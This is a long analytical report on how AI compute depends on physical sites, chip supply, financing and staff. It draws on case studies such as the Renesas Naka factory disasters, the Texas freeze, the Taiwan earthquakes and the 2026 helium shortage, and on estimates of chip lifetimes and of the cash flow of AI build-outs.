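The figures for new power generation and construction come from 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, and both are for new sites. Rebuilding a destroyed site may be quicker, because the owner already has the land, the permits and perhaps a working grid connection. It may also be slower, because after the fire AWS needed permission to turn the power back on and had to check stored data for damage before restoring service. In a continuing war, the owner may decide not to rebuild.

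Several of these steps can run at the same time, so the total depends on the slowest:

$$T = T_{\text{access}} + \max(T_{\text{power}},\ T_{\text{building}},\ T_{\text{chips}}) + T_{\text{installation}}$$

Suppose it takes 3 months to regain access to a site. Three jobs then run in parallel: new transformers and a power connection take 24 months, the building and its cooling take 12, and chip delivery takes 9. Installation and testing take another 3 months, so the site returns after 30. Getting the chips in half the time would not change this total. A spare set of transformers that cut the power work to 6 months would reduce it to 18, and the building would then be the slowest step. After the fire in Daejeon, staff had 98% of the systems running within seven weeks. The building was still usable, so they could skip most of these steps.

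An owner can prepare for some of the delays by keeping a few spare transformers, which cost little compared with an idle campus, especially if they fit several sites. Storing spare accelerators makes less sense because they lose value as newer chips appear and could be earning money if they were in use.

Moving an AI service to other sites would be harder than moving a typical business system out of the Gulf. An ordinary company's databases need relatively few standard servers, and AWS had enough of them in other regions for most customers to resume work. Colossus 2 alone has almost as much compute as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025, so a developer that lost a site of that size probably could not replace all of its compute elsewhere.

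Developers could make up part of the lost capacity by answering requests with a smaller model. If the smaller model needed a fifth as much computing per answer, a developer that had lost 80% of its capacity could still serve every user, though with worse answers. The developer would need to keep the smaller model ready at the surviving sites and to have decided in advance which customers would keep the better one.

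## Natural experiments in interrupted chip supply

Data centres need electricity continuously but need new chips only to expand or to replace broken ones, so today's AI services would keep running if every chip factory stopped tomorrow. Since 2011, earthquakes, a fire, a winter storm and a war have each interrupted chip production or the supply of its inputs. These interruptions show how long factories take to recover and how far the harm spreads to customers. None of them stopped the factories that make AI accelerators for more than a few days, so conclusions about a long stoppage have to be extrapolated.

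### How long installed chips would last

Chips and their memory failed at a rate of about 9 per 100 chips a year during Meta's Llama 3 training run. On the pessimistic assumption that every such failure was permanent and the owner had no spares, 91% of the chips would still work after a year without deliveries, and about 75% would after three years.

Deliveries would also take time to stop. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips, takes months to pass through hundreds of steps, and the chips then go to another plant for packaging. If a fire stops the wafer factory, the packaging plant can keep working on chips that left before the fire. Customers may notice nothing for weeks, but they also have to wait weeks for new chips after the factory restarts. A stoppage at the packaging plant would affect them sooner, because packaging comes near the end of the process.

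### Two disasters at one Japanese factory

Renesas Electronics' Naka factory, about 70 miles north-east of Tokyo, made roughly 20% of the world's automotive microcontrollers, the small chips that control functions such as fuel injection. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 brought down walls and ceilings there and damaged or destroyed hundreds of precision machines. *Implications of the Tohoku earthquake for Toyota's coordination mechanism* (Matsuo, 2015) reports that Renesas at first expected to need six months to restart mass production. It took less than three, because carmakers, electronics firms, equipment makers and builders sent up to 2,500 people a day to work around the clock.

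A retired Toyota production expert who helped lead the work described it in The Truth About Cars' *An Unsung Hero Recalls How A Worldwide Crisis Was Averted* (2013). Teams had to repair and realign 1,700 machines and other pieces of equipment. Many of the machines were imported, and the foreign technicians responsible for them had gone home, so the Japanese government helped bring the technicians back. Specialist firms rebuilt 150 chemical pumps within ten days.

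Renesas restarted its two production lines on 1 and 6 June (Renesas, 2011). It expected shipments to return to their old level by the end of September, counting output from its other factories and from outside manufacturers. The Toyota expert remembered full production at Naka in August, but Renesas's chief operating officer put the factory at 90% of its original capacity in September (Design News, *Renesas Recounts Japan Earthquake Recovery*, 2011).

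Toyota's own car plants were mostly undamaged, yet its production in Japan in April 2011 was 78% lower than a year earlier. Microcontrollers were only one cause, since Toyota had listed 500 parts that would be hard to obtain. But the microcontroller shortage exposed a mistake in Toyota's planning. Toyota had cut the share of these electronic systems that it bought from its main supplier, Denso, from 74% in 1992 to 44% in 2007. The earthquake revealed that Denso and the alternative suppliers all bought the same microcontrollers from Naka.

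Renesas had nine other wafer factories in Japan but could not easily move the work to them. It had inherited the factories from three companies, and each group had its own methods. Customers also certified individual production lines and had written software that depended on the exact response times of a particular chip. The Toyota expert thought that moving production would have taken nearly a year. Renesas was somewhat more optimistic and expected other factories to supply half of Naka's former capacity by October. One of these was a GlobalFoundries plant, which Renesas chose partly because it had once belonged to Hitachi and some Renesas engineers knew it.

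Ten years later, on 19 March 2021, a copper-plating machine at Naka caught fire. The damage was much smaller. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) lists 23 affected machines and reports that about three-quarters of the unfinished chips in the building were still usable. The stoppage cost about 13 billion yen in sales a month, and the company had 2 billion yen of finished chips in stock, enough to cover less than five days of those sales.

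Customers, equipment makers and builders helped again. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021), the company had arranged to receive 17 replacement machines by the end of April. Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity, and the company aimed for 100% by the end of May. It reached that level on 24 June, 97 days after the fire, and expected shipments to recover about a month later, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021). Losing 23 machines disrupted deliveries for around four months, even though the rest of the factory, its suppliers and its staff were unharmed.

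### A power cut in Texas and two earthquakes in Taiwan

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas power grid, and chip factories in Austin had to shut down. Data Center Dynamics reports that data centres in the state got through the storm. The factories did much worse, because they can lose weeks of production after a short power cut.

The Dutch chipmaker NXP lost electricity and most of its gas and water at two factories on 15 February 2021. Staff could not return to the production areas until 27 February, and NXP (2021) announced on 11 March that it had resumed initial operations. It lost about a month of wafer production and expected to lose about $100 million in revenue.

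NXP explains why restarting took so long. Even a planned shutdown takes about a week, and the restart another two. After an unplanned shutdown, engineers must first make the building and its chemical systems safe, then power up nearly 1,000 machines in each factory, measure the dust particles in each machine and inspect every unfinished wafer. Frozen pipes had also burst inside air-handling units that were supposed to last as long as the building, so workers cut holes in the roof and lowered in replacement parts by crane.

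Samsung's Austin factory regained power on 20 February but did not return to nearly normal output until late March, according to KVUE's *Samsung's Austin semiconductor back in action after February freeze*. The shutdown affected 71,000 wafers and cost Samsung between $270 million and $360 million.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has recovered quickly from earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake on 3 April 2024, about 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours, and all its factories were back to normal within three days. TrendForce's *TSMC to Recognize NTD 3 Billion Earthquake Loss* (2024) puts the cost at about $92 million after insurance.

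A weaker earthquake, of magnitude 6.4, struck closer to TSMC's southern factories on 21 January 2025 and cost the company more. TSMC (2025) reported that it had to scrap some unfinished wafers and estimated a loss of NT$5.3 billion after insurance, about half a day's revenue. It reported no structural damage and kept its forecast for the year.

| Event | Main damage | Production restarts | Recovery |
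|---|---|---|---|
| Naka earthquake, 2011 | Building and hundreds of machines | 82 days | 90% of capacity after about six months |
| Naka fire, 2021 | 23 machines | 29 days | 97 days for production, about four months for shipments |
| Texas freeze, NXP, 2021 | Burst pipes, interrupted wafers | Within 24 days | About a month of output lost by then |
| Texas freeze, Samsung, 2021 | 71,000 wafers affected | Not published | More than a month |
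| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Wafers and equipment | Hours | Three days |
| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Scrapped wafers | Not published | Normal by 10 February at the latest |

The Taiwanese record is good evidence that TSMC has prepared well for earthquakes of this size, but it provides little evidence about how the company would cope with a larger one that damages the buildings. TSMC warns investors that a prolonged disruption could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers.

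### Why one factory's recovery says little about losing a whole industry

The repairs at Naka depended on companies that the disaster had spared. If a war or a very large earthquake stopped the whole Taiwanese chip industry, the chemical suppliers, repair firms and experienced engineers nearest to a damaged factory would be affected too. Factories would also compete for the same help. In 2011 Renesas's customers could send thousands of people to Naka because it was the most urgent problem for many of them, but they could not have sent 2,500 people a day to each of ten factories.

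Replacement machines would be scarcer as well. After the 2021 fire, equipment makers had to find only about 20 machines, and Renesas still had to wait for some of them. A single factory like NXP's has nearly 1,000. Equipment makers would have to build most of the machines for a new industry from scratch, a few hundred at a time for the most complex kinds, and then send specialists to install them. Much of the knowledge needed to run the machines is unwritten, so losing the people who have it would slow rebuilding further.

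If TSMC stopped making the most advanced chips, other companies could not replace the lost production, because TSMC is usually the company they turn to for those chips. Renesas, by contrast, could shift some of its work to TSMC and GlobalFoundries in 2011, and it judged that about two-thirds of the products affected by the 2021 fire could be made elsewhere.

### How the damage reaches customers

Case histories can mislead because people write about the factories whose failures caused the most trouble. Two econometric studies avoid this bias by following many firms, whether or not a disaster hurt their customers.

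Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, mapped who supplied whom over more than three decades, using a US rule that makes listed companies name any customer that accounts for more than a tenth of their sales. When a major natural disaster, such as a hurricane or flood, hit a supplier but not its customer, they compared the customer's sales with those of similar firms whose suppliers were unaffected.

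When a disaster hit one of its suppliers, a customer's sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. Each dollar of sales that the supplier lost cost its customers about $2.40. Nearly all of the effect came from suppliers of specific inputs, meaning products that are hard to replace, while losing a supplier of ordinary goods had little measurable effect. The study used three measures of specificity: whether the product trades on an open market, how much the supplier spends on research, and how many patents it holds.

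The customer's other suppliers also lost sales, although no disaster had hit them. A carmaker without microcontrollers, for example, stops buying tyres. Similarly, if accelerator packaging stopped in Taiwan, the South Korean companies that make high-bandwidth memory would soon have nobody to sell it to.

In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) used records of which Japanese firms bought from which to study the 2011 earthquake. They compared firms outside the disaster area by how closely they were connected to firms inside it. Firms with a supplier in the area grew 3 to 4 percentage points more slowly in the following year, and firms with a customer there grew about 3 points more slowly. The effect also reached the customers' customers, weakening at each step. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's growth that year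 by 0.47 percentage points, although the worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5% of the country's output.

These are averages over many kinds of product, and AI accelerators are about as specific as an input can be, so the effect of losing them should be well above average. Both studies also rely on comparing affected firms with unaffected ones. This method could not measure the effect of Taiwan stopping exports of advanced chips, because every large buyer in the world would be affected at once, leaving no comparison group.

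### Helium after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran that began in 2026 caused a global shortage of helium, a hard-to-replace gas that chip factories use to carry heat away from wafers. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's supply, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off that share, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). A physicist interviewed for the article said that neon could do the same job but might cost 10,000 times as much.

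Other governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own supply. Russia restricted exports in April, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026). China imposed a temporary ban on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026). The United States had no public reserve to release, because it had finished selling its stockpile to a gas company in 2024.

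Taiwan was vulnerable because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Yet buyers changed their main supplier in about four months. By July, customs data showed that the United States had become the leading helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

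Chipmakers paid more for helium. Japan's largest industrial gas company, Nippon Sanso, raised its helium prices by more than 30% on average from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). There was also some rationing, with one of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, which has a factory in Minnesota, limiting its deliveries. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said in March that the war would almost certainly not affect it because it had enough stock and varied sources.

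Chip production does not seem to have fallen much, if at all. In November a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. This is weak evidence, since a plant can cut output without announcing it, but a large drop during an AI boom would have been hard to hide.

The likely explanation is that chipmakers can outbid other users. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, so a chip factory will pay much higher prices rather than stop production, while a shop that sells party balloons will not. A 30% loss of total supply therefore did not cut chipmakers' supply by 30%. Chipmakers would have less protection in a shortage of EUV scanners or advanced packaging, which have no other users to outbid. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, also points out that Asian factories have gone from relying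 heavily on one country for helium to relying heavily on another.

### Estimates for a long stoppage in Taiwan

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021) estimates that makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion in revenue if all of Taiwan's contract chip factories stopped for a year. It also estimates that if the factories stopped permanently, the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to build equivalent capacity. The report was published by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers.

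Three years is probably optimistic, because the sum comes to about $117 billion a year. That is close to what all the world's chipmakers spent on equipment in 2024, although part of the sum would pay for buildings. The association was also campaigning for US factory subsidies at the time, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. The figures date from before the AI boom, so a stoppage today would cost far more than they suggest.

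The effect on AI compute can be estimated separately by assuming that the stoppage ends all accelerator deliveries, that the world's stock of accelerators would otherwise double every year, and that 9% of installed chips fail permanently each year.

| Length of stoppage | Chips still working | Share of the planned stock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 98% | 82% |
| 6 months | 95% | 67% |
| 1 year | 91% | 46% |
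| 2 years | 83% | 21% |

After a year of interrupted supply, AI companies would have nearly as many chips as at the start but less than half as many as they had planned. Existing users could keep their service. Companies that had borrowed money or signed contracts expecting growth would be in difficulty long before the hardware wore out.

The result depends mostly on the assumed growth rate. If planned growth were only 50% a year, a one-year stoppage would leave the stock at 61% of its planned level. Chips already on their way to customers would delay the shortfall by a few months. But in a war, owners might also lose access to spare parts and networking equipment from Taiwan, which could raise the failure rate.

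### Factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany

Of the factories TSMC has been building abroad, only the one in Arizona currently makes chips for AI accelerators. It began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips made there. That wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, and Amkor, an American packaging company, began building another there in 2025, with production due in early 2028. Until such plants open, a stoppage in Taiwan would leave the Arizona factory's chips with no nearby plant to package them.

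TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, Japan, opened in February 2024 and began volume production at the end of that year. It makes older kinds of chip, mainly for cars and cameras. TSMC's factory in Dresden, Germany, a joint venture with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, is due to begin making similar chips by the end of 2027. Both factories would help carmakers through another disaster like the one at Naka, but neither was designed to make or package leading AI chips.

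Even a complete factory abroad would protect customers only against some kinds of failure. An earthquake in Taiwan would not damage TSMC's Arizona factory, but that factory shares an owner, manufacturing methods and many suppliers with those in Taiwan, and relies on the same engineers there to develop each new process. In August 2018 TSMC staff connected new equipment without first scanning it for malware. A virus spread through the company's shared network to factories in three Taiwanese cities, and TSMC needed about three days to restore them all.

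Buying from a second company would remove more of these shared causes, but it would make switching harder. Renesas's other factories were slow to take over Naka's work because they differed so much from it. After the 2021 fire, however, Renesas did not expect the same fault in the four surviving copper-plating machines, because their internal design differed from that of the machine that caught fire. Customers can reduce the delay in switching by preparing a second factory in advance. Renesas offered to make and approve the masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, for an alternative plant before anything went wrong. Preparing a second company's factory to make a leading accelerator would mean adapting the design to that company's process, which is expensive and has to be repeated for each new generation.

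## Financial evidence on dependence on continuing investment

A company can run out of money while all its machines work. Its service then depends on which bills it can still pay. The owner of an AI data centre needs money for running costs (mainly electricity, staff and repairs), for replacing chips that have worn out or become outdated, and for growth.

### Why a bankrupt owner's data centre keeps running

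A rough example shows how far revenue could fall before an owner switched its chips off. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $860 a year per chip. Suppose staff, repairs and other running costs bring the total to $2,000, and the owner rents the chip out for 70% of the year at $2 an hour, which earns about $12,300.

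If the owner also has to pay lenders $11,000 a year for that chip, it will fall about $700 short each year and eventually default. Lenders who took over the data centre would still do better to keep the chip running, because switching it off would save $2,000 a year but give up $12,300 in rent. Switching it off would make sense only if the rent fell below about 33 cents an hour, and that threshold doesn't depend on the debt.

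US bankruptcy law also helps, because it lets a company keep operating under Chapter 11 while a court holds off its creditors. Core Scientific, a cryptocurrency miner, filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022, kept mining, and emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024. It later agreed to host AI chips for CoreWeave.

The largest clouds earn far more than their running costs. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on revenue of $46 billion, and Google Cloud made $11.1 billion on $30.7 billion. Operating profit is what remains after subtracting running costs and depreciation, the part of the equipment's purchase price that a company counts as a cost each year, so revenue covered both the running costs and an allowance for replacing equipment. However, these figures include ordinary cloud services, and some of the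 revenue comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money.

### What happens when purchases stop

If owners stop buying chips, they lose capacity only as the old ones retire. Suppose every chip works for exactly five years. In a fleet of steady size, a fifth of the chips retire each year, so 40% are left after three years. A fleet that has been growing fast is much younger, and loses little at first. The share of capacity still in service t years after purchases stop is

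$$\frac{1 - g^{-(L-t)}}{1 - g^{-L}}$$

where L is the service life in years and g is the factor by which purchases had been growing each year.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In its notes on Nvidia's sales, it puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. The table uses these figures.

| Years without purchases | Steady fleet, 5-year life | Growing fleet, 3-year life | Growing fleet, 5-year life | Growing fleet, 6-year life |
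|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 64% | 95% | 98% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 85% | 94% |
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 61% | 84% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

If hardware lasts five years, AI companies would still have 85% of their capacity three years after their last purchase, and none after five. The earlier growth rate affects how gradually capacity declines, but when it runs out depends only on the hardware's service life.

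Replacement costs would rise in the same way. If hardware lasted five years, owners keeping capacity constant would have to buy about 3% as much computing capacity in the first year after the stop as they bought in the year before it, then 6%, 16%, 40% and 100% in the next four years. The cost in dollars would rise less if computing kept getting cheaper. Even so, a company that could easily afford replacements in the first two years might not be able to afford them in the fifth.

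Chip lifetimes vary in practice. Some chips fail early, as some of Meta's did during the Llama 3 training run, while others could work for longer than their owners plan to keep them.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Companies and their critics disagree about chip lifetimes, partly because they measure different things. The accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the cost of its equipment. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to reported costs if the company assumes a six-year life, and $10,000 a year if it assumes three. Assuming the longer life raises reported profits at first, but the company has paid the same cash either way.

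*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. In 2025, Meta raised its estimate for most such equipment from between four and five years to 5.5, according to Hudson Labs. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers the same year.

The investor Michael Burry thinks AI chips have an economic life of two to three years. National Law Review reports his estimate that using this figure could lower the big cloud providers' reported earnings by more than $176 billion in total over several years from 2026. Nvidia replied that its customers assume four to six years because they have seen chips last that long. Both sides have had a financial interest in the question, since Nvidia sells the chips and Burry had bet against its shares. SiliconANGLE estimates about five years, arguing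 that chips bought for training can later do less demanding work such as inference.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, its operating expenses and the return that investors require. The chip in the earlier example might already be obsolete by that test, because its revenue cannot cover the payments owed to lenders, even though that revenue is six times its running cost. The critics could therefore be right that investors will lose a lot of money, even if the chips continue to run AI models for years.

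Rental prices give some idea of how long that might last. The price of renting an H100 at short notice fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, or roughly a third a year, according to a SemiAnalysis index cited in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). If the $2 rent in the example fell at the same rate, it would be about 37 cents after four years and 24 cents after five, so the owner would switch the chip off during the fifth year.

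Extending that trend to 2026 may be too pessimistic, because computing capacity was scarce that year and customers had reason to keep renting older chips. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

How long owners keep old chips in service also depends on whether they can buy better ones. A company with a limited power supply may remove a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same electricity. If nobody could buy new chips, owners would lose this reason to retire old ones and might run them until they broke. If only the weaker companies lost their funding, their competitors would keep installing better chips and chip rental prices would keep falling. The weaker companies might therefore retire their chips sooner than if every company had lost funding.

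### How companies pay for the build-out

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending. The table combines figures, in billions of dollars, from Fitzgerald with those reported by 王.

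| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Companies define capital spending slightly differently, but together these four had a shortfall of about $26 billion. Over the previous twelve months they still had a surplus of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI calculated from company filings that capital spending at these four and Oracle had been growing by about 70% a year, and cash from operations by 23%. It projected that capital spending would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. The credit rating agency S&P Global expects the cash flow of a similar group to recover only by 2029.

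Companies with negative free cash flow need outside money to keep growing at the present pace, but could keep their existing data centres running without it. Meta generated about $32.8 billion in cash from operations in the quarter, after paying bills such as electricity. It also had more than $82 billion in cash and securities it could sell, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

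Their contracts would make it hard to stop spending immediately. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. It would have to keep paying for equipment and buildings it no longer wanted unless it could cancel these commitments, in which case its suppliers would bear the loss.

Technology companies increasingly rely on borrowing to fund AI investment. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Companies are also selling shares. Alphabet raised $85 billion this way, according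 to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

AI-related firms borrow from investment funds as well as banks. Loans that these funds make directly to companies are called private credit. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports that private credit to AI-related firms grew from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion in 2025.

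Off-balance-sheet commitments often arise when a separate company borrows money to build a data centre and leases it to a technology firm. For example, Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the facilities from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. This arrangement makes the technology firm's own debt look smaller, but the firm may have guaranteed the other company's loans. The BIS warns that the borrowing companies could have trouble refinancing their loans, or that lenders could call on the guarantees. Both are most likely when money is already short.

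### Money that goes round in a circle

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from it over five years. The provider's revenue rises by $2 billion a year, although nobody outside the arrangement has paid anything yet. If the developer fails in the second year, the provider loses most of the expected sales and the value of its investment at the same time. The provider may also have borrowed to build data centres for the developer.

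Such a deal can still make sense, because the supplier knows the market well and the developer may use the computing to attract customers whose payments eventually cover the cost. But other investors could mistake the supplier's own money for independent demand. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the bank's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and concluded that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to others. As in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of banks, these links could spread a small loss thinly or carry a large one to every company involved.

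OpenAI's finances show how much one developer relies on outside money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its costs were about $20.9 billion, and it would have to cut them by just over half to cover them from revenue alone. Pausing its research, which used about half its compute in 2025, might close much of the gap. But OpenAI would still have to pay for the unused compute unless its suppliers released it from its contracts.

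Cloud providers would then lose revenue too. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That equals about 9% of the combined revenue of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, though some of the money went to other suppliers. These providers could absorb the loss of one customer of this size more easily than a small company that had built a data centre for that customer.

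### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. Meta's shares fell 7% on 22 October, the day after it announced its results. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their largest one-day fall since the company went public. In one week in November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though share prices then partly recovered.

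A lower share price makes it more expensive for a company to raise money by selling new shares, but it does not reduce the cash the company already has. In October, the four large firms kept their spending plans for 2026 almost unchanged. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The firms' plans are weak evidence that spending can withstand a fall in share prices, because they were announced before most of the fall.

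The BIS warned in June that disappointing returns could cause a "sudden pullback in financing" and a long slump in investment, according to The Next Web (2026). The BIS compared the possible disruption in credit markets with the 2008 financial crisis. No such slump had begun by the end of November.

### When a specialised AI cloud fails

Neoclouds are companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Most have no large separate business to support them, and they expand with borrowed money. クラウド Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) reports a forecast that more than 80% of them will struggle to stay independent, despite strong demand for their chips. According to Feeley, Elon Musk said in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped lending to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk's company SpaceX competes with the neoclouds for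 customers, but it also borrows to buy chips, so he is familiar with this kind of lending.

Many neoclouds pledge their chips as security for loans, and Feeley argues that the chips lose value faster than the borrowers repay. Whether this happens depends on the repayment terms. Suppose a company borrows $70 million against chips worth $100 million, and their value falls by 57% in two years, as H100 rents did. The chips are then worth $43 million. If the company has been repaying the loan in equal instalments over five years, it still owes $42 million, which the chips just cover. If it has paid only interest, it owes the full $70 million and may be unable to refinance.

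Neoclouds could also fail together. If lenders quickly sold a bankrupt neocloud's chips, the price of used chips would drop, reducing the value of every other neocloud's collateral. Nvidia is exposed as well, according to The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*. In a wave of failures, it would lose customers while its new chips competed with cheap used ones.

A provider's financial failure usually affects customers more slowly than an outage does. Experts interviewed in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* (Kulp, 2026) expect most failures to lead to a restructuring or sale, after which a new owner would run the same chips at different prices. Under Chapter 11, a company can ask the court to let it drop unprofitable contracts, so a customer with a cheap long-term contract might lose its price even if the machines keep running.

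How hard it is to move to another provider depends on the workload. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Kulp that moving a training job would be a nuisance and might cause some delay, but moving a running AI service and its data would be much harder. Greg Clark of the IT company GDT warned that customers should not assume they could find replacement capacity. Customers can prepare by checking how they would get their data out.

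A failing provider is not always sold in an orderly way. In September 2013 the storage company Nirvanix told customers they had about two weeks to remove their data, and it filed for bankruptcy soon afterwards. A provider can own valuable equipment but lack the cash to pay next week's wages, and if nobody lends it money, it has to close before a buyer can take over.

### The comparison with fibre after 2000

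Optimists often compare AI data centres to the optical fibre that telecommunications companies laid in the late 1990s. Those companies borrowed heavily because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, much as AI suppliers now invest in their customers. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom that July.

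WorldCom's network kept running through its bankruptcy, and the company emerged in 2004 as MCI. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for a 61.5% stake in Global Crossing, which had listed $22 billion in assets when it went bankrupt. Investors lost most of their money, but the fibre remained, and later internet companies used it at low prices.

KPNQwest, whose Ebone network carried a large share of Europe's internet traffic, went bankrupt in May 2002, and Ebone shut down that summer. Other networks had so much spare capacity that most customers could switch. Customers of a failed AI cloud would have found switching much harder in late 2026, though a slump that reduced demand for AI would also free some chips.

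The comparison with fibre is weakest on how long the assets last. Fibre works for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips cannot be upgraded this way, and a chip left idle for five years until demand recovered would be close to the end of its life. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, with lives of about six years. Only the other 35%, spent on data centres with lives of seven to 40 years, resembles fibre in this respect. Feeley similarly expects lenders to recover more from sites with working power connections than from the chips inside them.

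The comparison with the telecommunications bust understates how much AI equipment is in use. Much of the fibre had never carried any traffic when its owners failed, whereas AI chips already have paying users. The largest owners of AI chips are also stronger than Global Crossing or WorldCom were, since all five firms that Epoch AI examined are profitable. The neoclouds resemble the failed telecommunications companies more closely.

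### What a funding stop would end first

If lenders and investors stopped supplying new money to AI companies, construction of new training clusters would probably slow within months. Builders have to make large payments before a site earns revenue, and a company can save the most cash by not starting its next site. Meta and the other large, profitable companies could still build from their own income, but not at the 2026 rate. Neoclouds might have to leave sites half finished.

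A developer in OpenAI's position would next have to cut large training runs on existing chips or find savings elsewhere, because these runs bring in no money until customers pay for the finished model. It might also limit free use, since each answer costs money. Some of the chips freed this way could serve paying customers, which would make up for early hardware losses.

Paid services that run existing models could last for years, because customers would pay well above what the chips cost to run. Prices might rise if developers could no longer afford to sell below cost, or fall if so many chips sat idle that their owners competed for customers. In either case, the number of working chips would hardly limit service in the first two or three years, unless the three-year estimate of chip lifetime is correct.

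If chips last five years, the harder period would be the fourth and fifth years, when owners would need many replacements. By then, chip factories that had lost most of their AI orders might have cancelled expansions, switched to other products and dismissed experienced staff. Renewed funding would not restore all of that capacity at once.

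## Staffing evidence on dependence on human work

Even a well-funded data centre needs people to deal with faults, replace broken parts and maintain the power and cooling. Labour statistics, strikes and one company's mass dismissals give some idea of how long AI services could run without these workers, although little of this evidence comes from AI data centres.

### How soon each kind of work would be missed

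The intervals in this table are rough because they depend on how many spares a site has and how much its software can do without human help.

| Work | When its absence is felt | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Hours | Faults that software cannot fix continue |
| Hardware repair | Days to weeks | Broken servers accumulate until the spares run out |
| Power and cooling maintenance | Weeks to months | Filters clog, batteries age and generators may not start |
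| Running and servicing chip factories | Continuously | Machines stop and unfinished wafers can spoil |

A lack of incident response would go unnoticed only until the next incident, and the *AIDA* registry lists roughly one a day each for OpenAI and Anthropic. By contrast, users of AI services might not notice an idle chip factory for months.

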